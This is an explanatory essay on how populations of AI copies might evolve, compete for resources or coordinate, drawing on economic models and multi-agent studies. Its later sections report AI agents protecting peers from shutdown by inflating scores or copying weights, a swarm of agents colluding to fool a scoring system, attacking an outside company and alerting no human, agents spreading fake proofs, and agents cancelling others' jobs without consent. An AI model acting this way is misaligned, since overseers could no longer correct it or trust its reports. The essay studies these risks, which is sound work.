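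A workforce of 300 million AI copies no longer seems far-fetched, since Epoch AI's estimate of 30 to 170 million copies of leading models is not much lower. But that estimate covers chips that belong to many companies and run different models. Rival governments would probably also fight over such a workforce, or put it to military use, long before the copies could start work on a common plan. Organising 300 million new workers within a year also seems doubtful, given how hard it is to manage even a thousand people, although copies that share a goal would need less managing than people do.

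Karnofsky's argument is about what such a population could do if it turned against people for any reason, but it doesn't show that the copies would want to. They would want to only if training produced schemers, or fitness-seekers whose ambitions grow with their opportunities, and if the copies also shared an impersonal goal or someone offered to reward them all.

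## AI copies shaped by competition and replication

The goals that makers give an AI, on purpose or by accident, may matter less than which of its variants multiply. If some variants spread faster than others, and copies resemble the systems they came from, the fastest-spreading variant will eventually make up most of the population. This can happen even if its makers don't intend it and the variant has no goals.

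Even a tiny growth advantage can let one variant dominate the population, given enough time. The arithmetic is the same as for competing motives in training, except that here whole systems compete after training has ended. If a variant grows 1% faster than the rest, the ratio of its copies to all other copies is multiplied by 1.01 each generation. A variant that starts as one copy in a million makes up half the population after about 1,390 generations and 99% after about 460 more. With a 10% advantage, it would reach half after about 145 generations.

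How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. 1,390 generations take less than four years if AI systems copy themselves every day, but 1,390 years if companies replace them once a year. In the slower case, people will almost certainly have intervened before the end.

An economist might object that customers choose which AI systems to buy and won't knowingly pay for one that spends their money on copying itself. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models when that objection holds.

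### Machines that make machines

The economy in the model has two inputs, hardware and electricity. The supply of electricity is fixed, and the hardware wears out each period. Output can be new hardware or consumption goods for people. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but if only hardware is added, each additional unit raises output by less than the one before.

An invented formula with these features (nearly all of the ones Ely and Szentes require) is

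output = 4 × H × E ÷ (H + E)

where H is the number of machines and E, the electricity, is fixed at 100 units.

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Beyond that, another machine adds less to output than it costs to replace.

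Each machine runs on an AI, which Ely and Szentes describe by a single number, h. The machine first makes h new machines and copies its own software onto them. It then turns its remaining output into consumption goods. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug any machine, but they can't rewrite the software.

With 100 machines, each produces 2 units of output. The efficient AI therefore has an h of 1, so each machine replaces itself and makes one unit for people. Ely and Szentes then let copying errors give a few machines a slightly different h. At first, the altered machines are too few to affect prices. The economy counts as stable if no such variant can outgrow the normal machines.

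### Why transparency keeps production efficient

In the efficient economy, a consumption good, a normal machine and a unit of electricity each sell for 1. A firm buys one machine and one unit of electricity for 2. It sells one new machine and one consumption good for 2, so it breaks even, as firms do under perfect competition.

Now suppose a copying error produces a machine with an h of 1.1, which makes 1.1 new machines and only 0.9 consumption goods. If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay for such machines. The variant's owner then spends 1 on electricity and earns 0.9, a loss even if the machine was free. The owner can't get the consumption goods without the worthless machines, because the variant makes the machines first. So the owner unplugs it, and the variant dies out.

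Transparency makes this outcome possible, but buyers also have to pay less for machines that copy themselves too much. If they paid 1 for every machine regardless of its software, the variant's owner would earn 0.9 from goods and 1.1 from machines, and would break even like everyone else. The variant would then get its full share of electricity and spread.

### Why opacity leads to zero consumption

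If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. The variant makes 1.1 copies of itself for every copy a normal machine makes, so its population grows 10% faster per generation.

Ely and Szentes consider the intermediate case the most realistic. Buyers see a noisy signal of how many machines the parent machine made:

signal = new machines made + random error

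The error lies between −a and +a. If a is 0.1, a normal machine gives a reading between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers pay the normal price for any machine with a reading in that range, because almost every such machine is normal. A reading above 1.1 exposes a variant. The worst that can happen to the variant is that buyers then destroy all its offspring. Even so, it grows by at least

h × (probability that the reading stays in the normal range)

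per generation. The invented numbers below assume that errors become steadily rarer towards the edges of the range.

| Extra machines made by the variant | Chance of exposure | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 2% | 2% | just under 1 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |

A variant that makes 5% too many machines soon disappears, but one that makes 1% too many spreads. Halving the deviation halves the variant's advantage but cuts its chance of exposure to a quarter. The penalty therefore falls faster than the advantage, and below some threshold a deviation always gives the variant a net advantage. More precise signals lower that threshold, but never to zero.

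The efficient economy is therefore not stable. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable equilibrium, machines produce nothing but machines. In the example, 300 machines share the 100 units of electricity. Each gets a third of a unit, produces one unit of output, and uses it all to replace itself. A variant programmed to make more machines has no extra output to make them with, and one programmed to make fewer dies out. People still own all the electricity, but its price has fallen to zero and they consume nothing.

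No machine in this economy wants to survive. The number h is part of a program, the variants come from copying errors, and owners can freely shut machines down. The result therefore doesn't rely on the argument that survival is useful for almost any goal.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The theorem identifies which states can last, but not how long the others take to collapse. With an error range of 0.1 and the strictest possible buyers, the fastest-growing variant in the example needs about 2,800 generations to go from one in a million to half the population. If monitoring becomes ten times more precise, the fastest variant grows only 0.005% faster than normal machines and needs about 276,000 generations. Better monitoring can't make the efficient economy stable, but it can delay the collapse so long that people have plenty of time to try other remedies.

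The result also depends on how the error is distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that its probability changes smoothly, so errors close to the maximum are very rare. If every error between −0.1 and +0.1 were equally likely, the variant that makes 1% too many machines would face a 5% chance of exposure. It would shrink by about 4% per generation, and strict buyers could keep the economy efficient. The claim that any opacity prevents efficiency therefore holds for smooth errors, which are probably more common, but not for every kind of error.

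A more important assumption is that nobody can repair the software. A company that runs a million copies of an AI system can compare each copy with the original file and restore any that differ, without understanding the code. This removes the copying errors that start the process in the model. Checking against the original doesn't help when AI systems design or train their successors, because a successor is supposed to differ and somebody has to judge whether the difference is an improvement. Ely and Szentes mention the use of AI to train AI as a present-day example of what they have in mind.

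Cowen raised other objections in a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post about an early draft, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. He welcomed finally having a formal model of these claims, but suggested that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Rising costs limit how many machines there can be, but they apply to normal machines too, and the variant only needs to grow faster than those. If costs reduce every machine's output from 2 to 1.8, a variant with an h of 1.01 still makes its 1.01 machines first, and people bear the whole loss.

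Cowen also objected that people in the draft could do little except destroy a variant when they detected it, and that a good contract between people and machines might do better. This objection works for machines that value something a contract can offer, but the machines in the model don't, so no payment could change their behaviour. Kolt similarly doubts that bonuses can motivate AI agents. People could still make contracts with each other. For example, a firm that sells machines might have to give refunds if the machines' descendants made too few consumption goods. Buyers would then have many readings instead of one, which would make monitoring more precise and the variant slower.

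Finally, Cowen suggested that variants might multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people. The owners of those machines could then become allies against the variants, but people would lose whatever the displaced machines had been making for them.

### Hendrycks's argument and the domestication reply

The machines in the model differ in only one number, but real AI systems can differ in many ways. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection among them would favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must inherit the difference. AI systems arguably meet all three, since companies run many different ones, keep and copy the most successful,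 and build new ones from old ones.

Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own kind at the expense of others. The main exceptions are kindness to relatives and the exchange of favours. He thinks neither is likely to protect people, because we are not related to AI systems, and systems far more capable than us would gain little from our favours.

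Competition pushes companies to loosen their control over AI agents. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than a rival firm's agent told not to get caught. If undetected offences add 2% a year to the rival firm's growth (an invented figure), and the two firms start at the same size, the rival will be about twice as large as the other after 35 years. Firms also fall behind if they keep people in charge of decisions that AI agents could make faster, so people hand over more and more of these decisions.

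The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this would make them selfish. Dogs also meet the conditions, but for thousands of years people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which produced mostly obedient animals. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People control it in a domesticated population and can select for docility if they want to. A population goes feral when it escapes this control and breeds on its own.

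By this standard AI is still domesticated. GPT-5 came from its developer's decisions about what to build, test and release, not from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild. Developers also introduce changes deliberately and borrow ideas from rivals, whereas most biological evolution works through small accidental changes passed from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

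They add that market competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety record, so one that neglects safety can lose customers. Security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, under strict regulation.

But a crash is easy to see, whereas deep learning systems are opaque even to their engineers, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. They reply that breeders managed without knowing anything about genes, though they mention that potato breeding sometimes produced poisonous plants. The Ely-Szentes model suggests that this reply is incomplete, because breeding for docility works only on disobedience that the breeder notices. Buyers in the model prefer machines that serve people and reject every deviation they can see, yet the deviations they can't see still accumulate.

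Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge two limits to how much domestication should reassure us. A domesticated AI need not be safe, because an army could breed systems for killing just as people have bred dogs for fighting. And a selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. They reply that this scenario starts with an AI that is already selfish, so it can't explain how AI would become selfish. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but an AI could have acquired a selfish goal in training, so the danger remains even if natural selection doesn't cause it.

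### Evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (PNAS, April 2026), gives a broader warning about AI systems that can themselves evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral populations, but Müller and colleagues are much less confident that breeders will stay in control.

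One reason is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a million self-copying programs are good at hiding. A sweep deletes 99.9% of the ordinary programs but only half of the hiders, leaving about 1,000 ordinary programs and 50 hiders. When the survivors have multiplied back to a million, nearly 5% of them are hiders. After a second sweep of the same kind, hiders make up about 96% of the survivors, so a very effective method of control can lose much of its effect after two uses.

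Another reason is that developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive them and escape, whereas farmers bred cows for milk, which didn't help cows escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the danger doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. AI could also evolve much faster than organisms, because a system can pass on what it has learned and improve its own design without waiting for lucky mutations. Müller and colleagues conclude that people need complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

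Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that greater ability doesn't bring a wish to escape. Chess programs have become far better than any human player and are no harder to control. This example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program doesn't know that it is a program or that anyone could switch it off. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to build systems that know such things because they will be more useful.

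Control over AI is also already divided. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues point out that later users may select for traits the developer didn't want. A social media platform may favour systems that hold attention, and a criminal may favour ones that get past security filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, some of them bad. He adds that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce one dominant selfish type. That last point is reasonable, but victims of fraud are harmed about as much whether a criminal or blind selection favoured the program responsible.

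The two sides come closest on feral AI. Boudry thinks that some systems will probably escape or be released eventually, and that people would find them very hard to eliminate. He expects a long arms race like the one with computer viruses, in which defenders use well-behaved AI to hunt down the rest. He notes that predators and parasites rarely wipe out the species they live on. Humans are an exception, since our ancestors exterminated several species of large animals far less intelligent than themselves. Boudry answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people, so his optimism depends on the domesticated systems being capable and loyal enough.

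Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeders may miss rare but catastrophic failures, because they have to judge a complex system by its behaviour. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A million copies doing one task a day would then cause about ten disasters daily. These figures are invented, but any test much smaller than the eventual population has the same weakness. Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already replicated themselves in experiments, which could allow uncontrolled evolution.

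They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this principle leaves out what is lost by giving up a useful technology, and that it did damage when governments applied it to nuclear power and vaccines. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. The remaining dispute is mostly about how near that danger is.

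Regulators would need a way to tell when selection among AI copies was passing out of human control. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) bases its test on the question "Can this system become a lineage?" It proposes checking five things: whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether its memories or tools pass to those copies, whether anything makes the copies differ, whether some copies do better than others, and whether the system has access to the outside world. A modest system could meet all five conditions even if a very capable one met none. Rana and Singh would also have developers keep records of each system's ancestry and would tie permission to release it to fixed limits, such as a ban on agents that acquire their own cloud computing.

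### The race for land and energy

If AI systems multiplied, for whatever reason, they would compete with people for land and energy. Korinek studied this competition by treating both humans and machines as entities that absorb resources and supply services. His September 2018 talk introduces the "absorption frontier", the set of all combinations of human and machine numbers that an economy can sustain.

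Here is an invented economy with a fixed amount of land, in which a machine does the work of four people:

output = 100 × √(people + 4 × machines)

Each person and each machine needs one unit of output to keep going. Half of output goes to landowners and half to workers, human or machine.

| Machines | People the economy can sustain | Wage per person | Share of land income that goes to people |
|---|---|---|---|
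| 0 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 6,667 | 13,333 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.17 | 56% |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0.13 | 0% |

The first 6,667 machines produce more than they absorb, so the economy can support a third more people than before. After that, each extra machine absorbs more than it adds. If each machine did only one person's work, there would be no such gain, and each would take one person's place from the start.

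The economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls the resources. If people own all the land and the machines get only their upkeep, people can stop at 6,667 machines. If the machines keep some of the land income and spend it on more machines, the economy moves down the table. Korinek thinks machines could gain control of resources legally, by being more productive and more patient than people, or illegally, by outwitting people or using force. Computer viruses already absorb resources that nobody agreed to give them. The economy in the last row works without people, since the machines produce for each other, so people can't count on being needed as customers.

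In every row of the table, wages are too low to cover a person's needs, so people survive on income from land. In his earlier talk, Korinek derives what he calls an "Iron Law": if machines keep getting more productive, both human wages and the number of people fall towards zero, with three exceptions.

People survive if machines own nothing beyond their upkeep, as in the first two rows. They also survive if machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into human goods. This seems unlikely, because farms and data centres both need energy, and a field can hold solar panels instead of wheat. The only other case in which people survive is if machines need some kind of human labour. They do today, because people build and repair the power stations and chip factories, but this becomes less true as robots improve.

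Korinek suggested in 2018 that the race might already have begun. He pointed to the rising cost of programmers and of land in Silicon Valley, and to labour's falling share of income. The Darden School of Business reported his estimate that the part of the economy serving intelligent machines had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade, while the part serving humans had almost stagnated. These observations fit his theory but can't confirm it, because technology companies with human shareholders would also bid up programmers' wages, and the shareholders would get the profits.

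He proposed three policies. Governments could pay everyone a subsistence income, which might become cheaper as technology improves. They could create a "human reservation" by giving people restricted property rights, presumably so that machines could never buy everything people need. Or they could steer technological progress in directions that suit people better.

In the Ely-Szentes economy, people own all the electricity and still end up with nothing, because its market price falls to zero. Owning a scarce resource protects people only if they can keep it for their own use or exchange it for things they need. Such a reservation would therefore have to set aside land and energy to produce goods for humans, not just give people shares in that land and energy.

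More recently, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggested in *The future of tax policy* that governments may eventually want to tax the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate. Their more technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, compares such a tax to harvesting a population that grows by itself, such as fish or trees, where taking more now leaves less to grow.

Suppose the machines own 1,000 units of resources, which grow by 10% a year. A tax that takes all the growth raises 100 a year forever. A tax that takes half the growth raises 50 in the first year but lets the resources grow by 5% a year, so annual revenue reaches 100 after about 14 years and 200 after about 28. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future, and patient people would choose the lower tax in this example. That choice would leave the machines with more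 land and energy, and people would have to trust that the government could still collect the tax 28 years later.

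## Do copies of the same model act together or as rivals?

Patel's automated firm works because every copy wants what the boss wants, and Karnofsky's takeover scenario needs millions of copies to follow one plan. In models of AI labour markets, copies compete for the same jobs, and a principal can use one copy to check another. If copies of a model usually act together, both the firm and the takeover become more plausible, and wages and reputation have much less influence on how the copies behave. If copies usually act as rivals, the labour-market models are the better guide.

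Copies could act together because they share weights, instructions or a principal, and they often share all three. Two copies of Claude that negotiate for a buyer and a seller share only their weights. A Claude agent and a GPT agent that follow one customer's instructions have different weights but the same instructions and principal.

Copies of a model can have self-interested goals even when their instructions are identical. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of traders who each aim to maximise their own profit. By contrast, the planner, programmer and reviewer in a software team have different jobs but no independent goals.

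Safety researchers distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible aims fail to work together. In conflict, the agents' aims clash. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms someone else, as when pricing agents keep prices high. Both allies and rivals can miscoordinate, so a bad result for the group doesn't show that its members were rivals.

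### Teams with a shared goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. The two setups had the same weights, overall goal and principal, and differed only in the number of agents and the division of work.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which costs

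(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between patients' safety and the budget. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but 5 points and 1 point for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Knowing a model's ability therefore doesn't help much in predicting how a team of its copies will behave.

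Nothing in the set-up made the copies compete. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Each programmer had one part to write, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Allowing for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for 84% of the gap on that task, but they account for much less of the gap on the news task.

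Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write down the safety requirements worked best. For nearly every model, this brought teams close to or above the single agent's level. The improvement supports the diagnosis, because the change affected who was responsible but not the goal.

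A shared goal is therefore not enough to give copies the high coordination score that Imas and colleagues' giant firm requires. Someone also has to do the work that falls between the other jobs. This remedy was simple, which is a reason to doubt that poor coordination will prevent a takeover.

Similarity can itself prevent agents from coordinating, because agents with the same information tend to make the same choice, even when a task requires them to make different ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents sent requests to two resources, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In some groups all nine agents saw the same random number, and in others each saw a different one. Giving agents different numbers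 barely changed how often they chose A (158 of 216 requests, compared with 160 when the numbers were the same). But it mixed the choices within each group, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

### One agent for each user

Copies in a labour market would work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested something close to this in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had their own agent with separate instructions, and the agents could message each other. All the agents in both arrangements ran the same model.

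A single agent generally did better than a team. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. The gap was smaller when agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline, with teams at 81% and the single agent at 92%.

Much of the evidence points to miscoordination, though this looks like rivalry. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. Determined rivals would have taken as much of the budget as they could. Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to get the most value out of the budget. Results improved at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. Agents that cared only about their own users would have had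 little reason to take that advice.

In another setting, agents placed group orders for food or travel, and one user made a special request. The request was nearly always delivered to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message had entered its working context. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 46% succeeded without any change, and 73% succeeded with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

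GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually produced more total value, so some of the interference may have served the group. Paliskara and colleagues also cite research by Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war. Copies can evidently become rivals when their principals want different things, but some models seem to do so more readily than others.

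### Protecting other models from shutdown

A principal who distrusts one copy might ask another to check its work. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether the checker reports honestly when doing so would get the other agent shut down. In one scenario, a model had to score 20 answers from another agent. Company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold, and the answers were bad enough to fall below it. In other scenarios, the model could switch off the shutdown mechanism or copy the other agent's weights to a different server.

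Without being told to, all eight models in the study sometimes protected the other agent, at rates of up to 99%. They did so more when the other agent had cooperated with them before.

The supplement to the follow-up study *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes the standard set-up, in which both agents have the same family name, such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2". The models might therefore have been protecting members of their own model family. Fortune (2026) quoted the researchers as suggesting either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity".

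A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, helps separate these explanations. It kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the protection given to people and to AI agents did not differ significantly. This looks more like leniency towards colleagues than solidarity among copies. The replication confirmed the direction of the original effect in most scenarios, but not its size.

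A lenient checker is a problem for the principal, whatever the reason for its leniency. But inflating another copy's score falls far short of joining it in a plan.

### Two swarms

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the records, and describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran one internal model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. All the agents had the same principal and the same kind of task, but mostly different targets, and their task instructions didn't ask them to help each other.

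Many of the tasks could not be done by the permitted method, so the agents looked for ways to fool the scoring system. In about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and developed rules for claiming jobs and vetoing each other's plans. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

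The agents had a common interest, because a trick that worked for one would probably work for many. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scoring system, and only 21 in helping other agents or the group. But some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, so that others could learn from the result. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this unless it had nothing left to lose, and several believed they were in that position. One that still had a large budget reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to sacrifice its run.

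Other agents put their own task first. One proposed an experiment that would send the group information about the scorer, but abandoned its own attempt minutes before finishing because the experiment might have made it fail its task. Agents also ignored requests to wait, and one accidentally impersonated another. Some eventually began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

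This was collusion on a large scale, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. But it doesn't show that shared weights caused the collusion, because agents running the other model joined in too, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

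At Google DeepMind, some copies of a model cheated while others resisted, though all had the same weights, the same principal, and orders not to cheat. The technology site tbreak reports that Davide Paglieri and colleagues set 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One copy found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake proofs had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a quarter of the agents resisted without anyone asking them to. Some warned others, and some staged a boycott. One confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, and reported it.

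The two cases may have turned out differently because cheating harmed other agents in only one of them. At OpenAI, a successful trick would have helped the other agents. In DeepMind's experiment, the first agent to submit a proof took that problem permanently, so every fake proof left fewer problems for the honest agents. DeepMind's agents could also file a bug report, while some of OpenAI's saw no easy way to reach a human. The models and their training were different too, so we can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most.

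Agents can also cooperate without sharing weights. In the AI Village, a public project run by AI Digest, models from different companies work side by side. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes gaming contests in which agents announced which games they were beating, and their competitors copied them. On another occasion, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents accepted that it existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that such errors compound when other agents write them down and base decisions on them. Mixing different models may therefore cancel out fewer of their mistakes than one would hope.

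### Would a variety of AI systems protect people?

Copies of one model might unite against people, but *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that having many different models to keep each other in check wouldn't help much. It says that training gives AI systems strange goals that nobody intended, and that a thousand systems with a thousand strange goals are no better for people than one. It argues that people would flourish in the long run only if at least some of the systems wanted them to. If one in ten did, those systems might strike a deal that secured a tenth of the universe for people. But the supplement argues that developers are nowhere near able to build such a system even one time in ten.

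If each new model had an independent 10% chance of caring about people in the right way, there would be about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of 20 models did. If each model's chance were 0.1%, that figure would be about 2%. Extra copies of the same model would hardly change these figures. Models from different companies may not be fully independent either, since the companies use similar methods and data.

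The argument is sound up to a point, because adding more systems that don't care about people won't produce one that does. But it is weaker while people still control the rewards, because a system that doesn't care about people may still expose another if it gains by doing so. In DeepMind's experiment, the agents that resisted exposed cheating by copies of themselves, so a useful check may not require systems with different weights.

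But such checks can also fail completely. At OpenAI, agents running two different models took part in the attack, and none of them told a human. Using different models seems to help only if some of the systems have a reason to side with people. If that reason is a reward that people control, it will disappear when they lose control of the reward.

### An experiment that could settle the question

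None of these studies changes whose interests the copies serve while keeping everything else the same.

| Study or case | Weights | Instructions | Principal | What the comparison changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Same | Shared goal, different jobs | Same | Number of agents, division of work and responsibility |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Same | Different for each user | Different for each agent | Number of agents and number of principals per agent |
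| Potter and colleagues | Same model family by default | Only the checker has a task | Same | History of cooperation |
| OpenAI's swarm | About 95% the same | Similar tasks, mostly different targets | Same | Nothing; it was an incident |
| DeepMind's swarm | Same | Same rules, with competition for problems | Same | No comparison between groups |
| AI Village | Different | Shared goals or contests | Same | No controlled comparison |

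*Worse Together* comes closest to answering this question. With a shared computing budget, the single Opus 5 agent reached 64% of the best possible result and the teams reached 30%. But that gap combines the effect of dividing the work among several agents with the effect of dividing their loyalties.

A better experiment would use four copies of one model in every group, with the same jobs, tools and information. In some groups, each copy would serve its own user. In others, each copy would still handle its own user's jobs but try to get the most value for all four users. If the second kind of group reached 60%, nearly all of the gap would come from the copies' different goals. If it reached only 35%, nearly all of it would come from dividing the work. In a third kind of group, the company would decide whether to use each copy again based on that copy's own results. This would test whether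 copies can become rivals for their own sake, rather than only on behalf of their users.

To find out whether shared weights matter, the researchers would repeat all of this with groups of four different models of similar ability. They would also vary whether the agents know that the others are copies, since an agent can't favour copies of itself without recognising them. If copies that serve different users give up more for each other than different models do, shared weights would create a loyalty that competes with the users' interests, and a coordinated takeover would look more likely. If copies and different models behave alike, a million copies working for a million people would probably act much like a market.

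## Do AI agents behave as profit maximisers and paid workers?

Economists who model AI agents as profit maximisers or paid workers assume that what the agents want stays fairly constant, and that instructions or pay change their behaviour predictably. Researchers can test both assumptions on the language models behind today's AI agents. The best of these have become fairly good at pursuing profit when told to, but there is much less evidence that they will work harder for a reward.

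### Whether models have stable preferences

Suppose a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. The drinks then can't be ranked from best to worst, and a trader could go on forever charging the model a small fee to swap its drink for one it prefers.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such cycles in 23 models. They compiled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model appears to value it, and a spread, because the answers vary. The chance that the model picks x over y is

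P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is the average utility, σ the spread, and Φ the function that turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average is 1 higher and both spreads are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time. Preferences are coherent if one set of numbers predicts nearly all the answers. The fit improved as models became more capable, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

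Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The second preference looks like self-interest that a wage could appeal to, if these answers reflect something that drives the model's behaviour.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, give reasons to doubt this. They asked GPT-4o about nationalities again, and it again ranked countries unequally when a four-point scale forced it to take a side. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored the same. In surveys of five models, reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The models were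 also hard to steer. When they were told to answer as people from a particular country would, their answers were about six times as far from real people's answers as different countries' answers are from each other. Tuning the prompt automatically reduced this to about twice as far.

These results conflict less than they appear to. A forced choice can produce a complete ranking from very weak preferences, and "No preference" may just be the polite answer GPT-4o learned in training. We can't infer from either result how a model behaves when it has work to do.

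Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer by making 20 models start on whatever they chose. Some choices were between a task and the same task at twice the length. At equal output length, models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed this aversion more strongly, and their choices between questions contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Nearly every model also preferred questions that invited abstract reflection, which models tend to write when free to write anything, over questions that real people had asked. Wang and colleagues call this "leisure". A company selling AI labour would gain nothing from either preference, so it seems unlikely that anyone trained for them on purpose.

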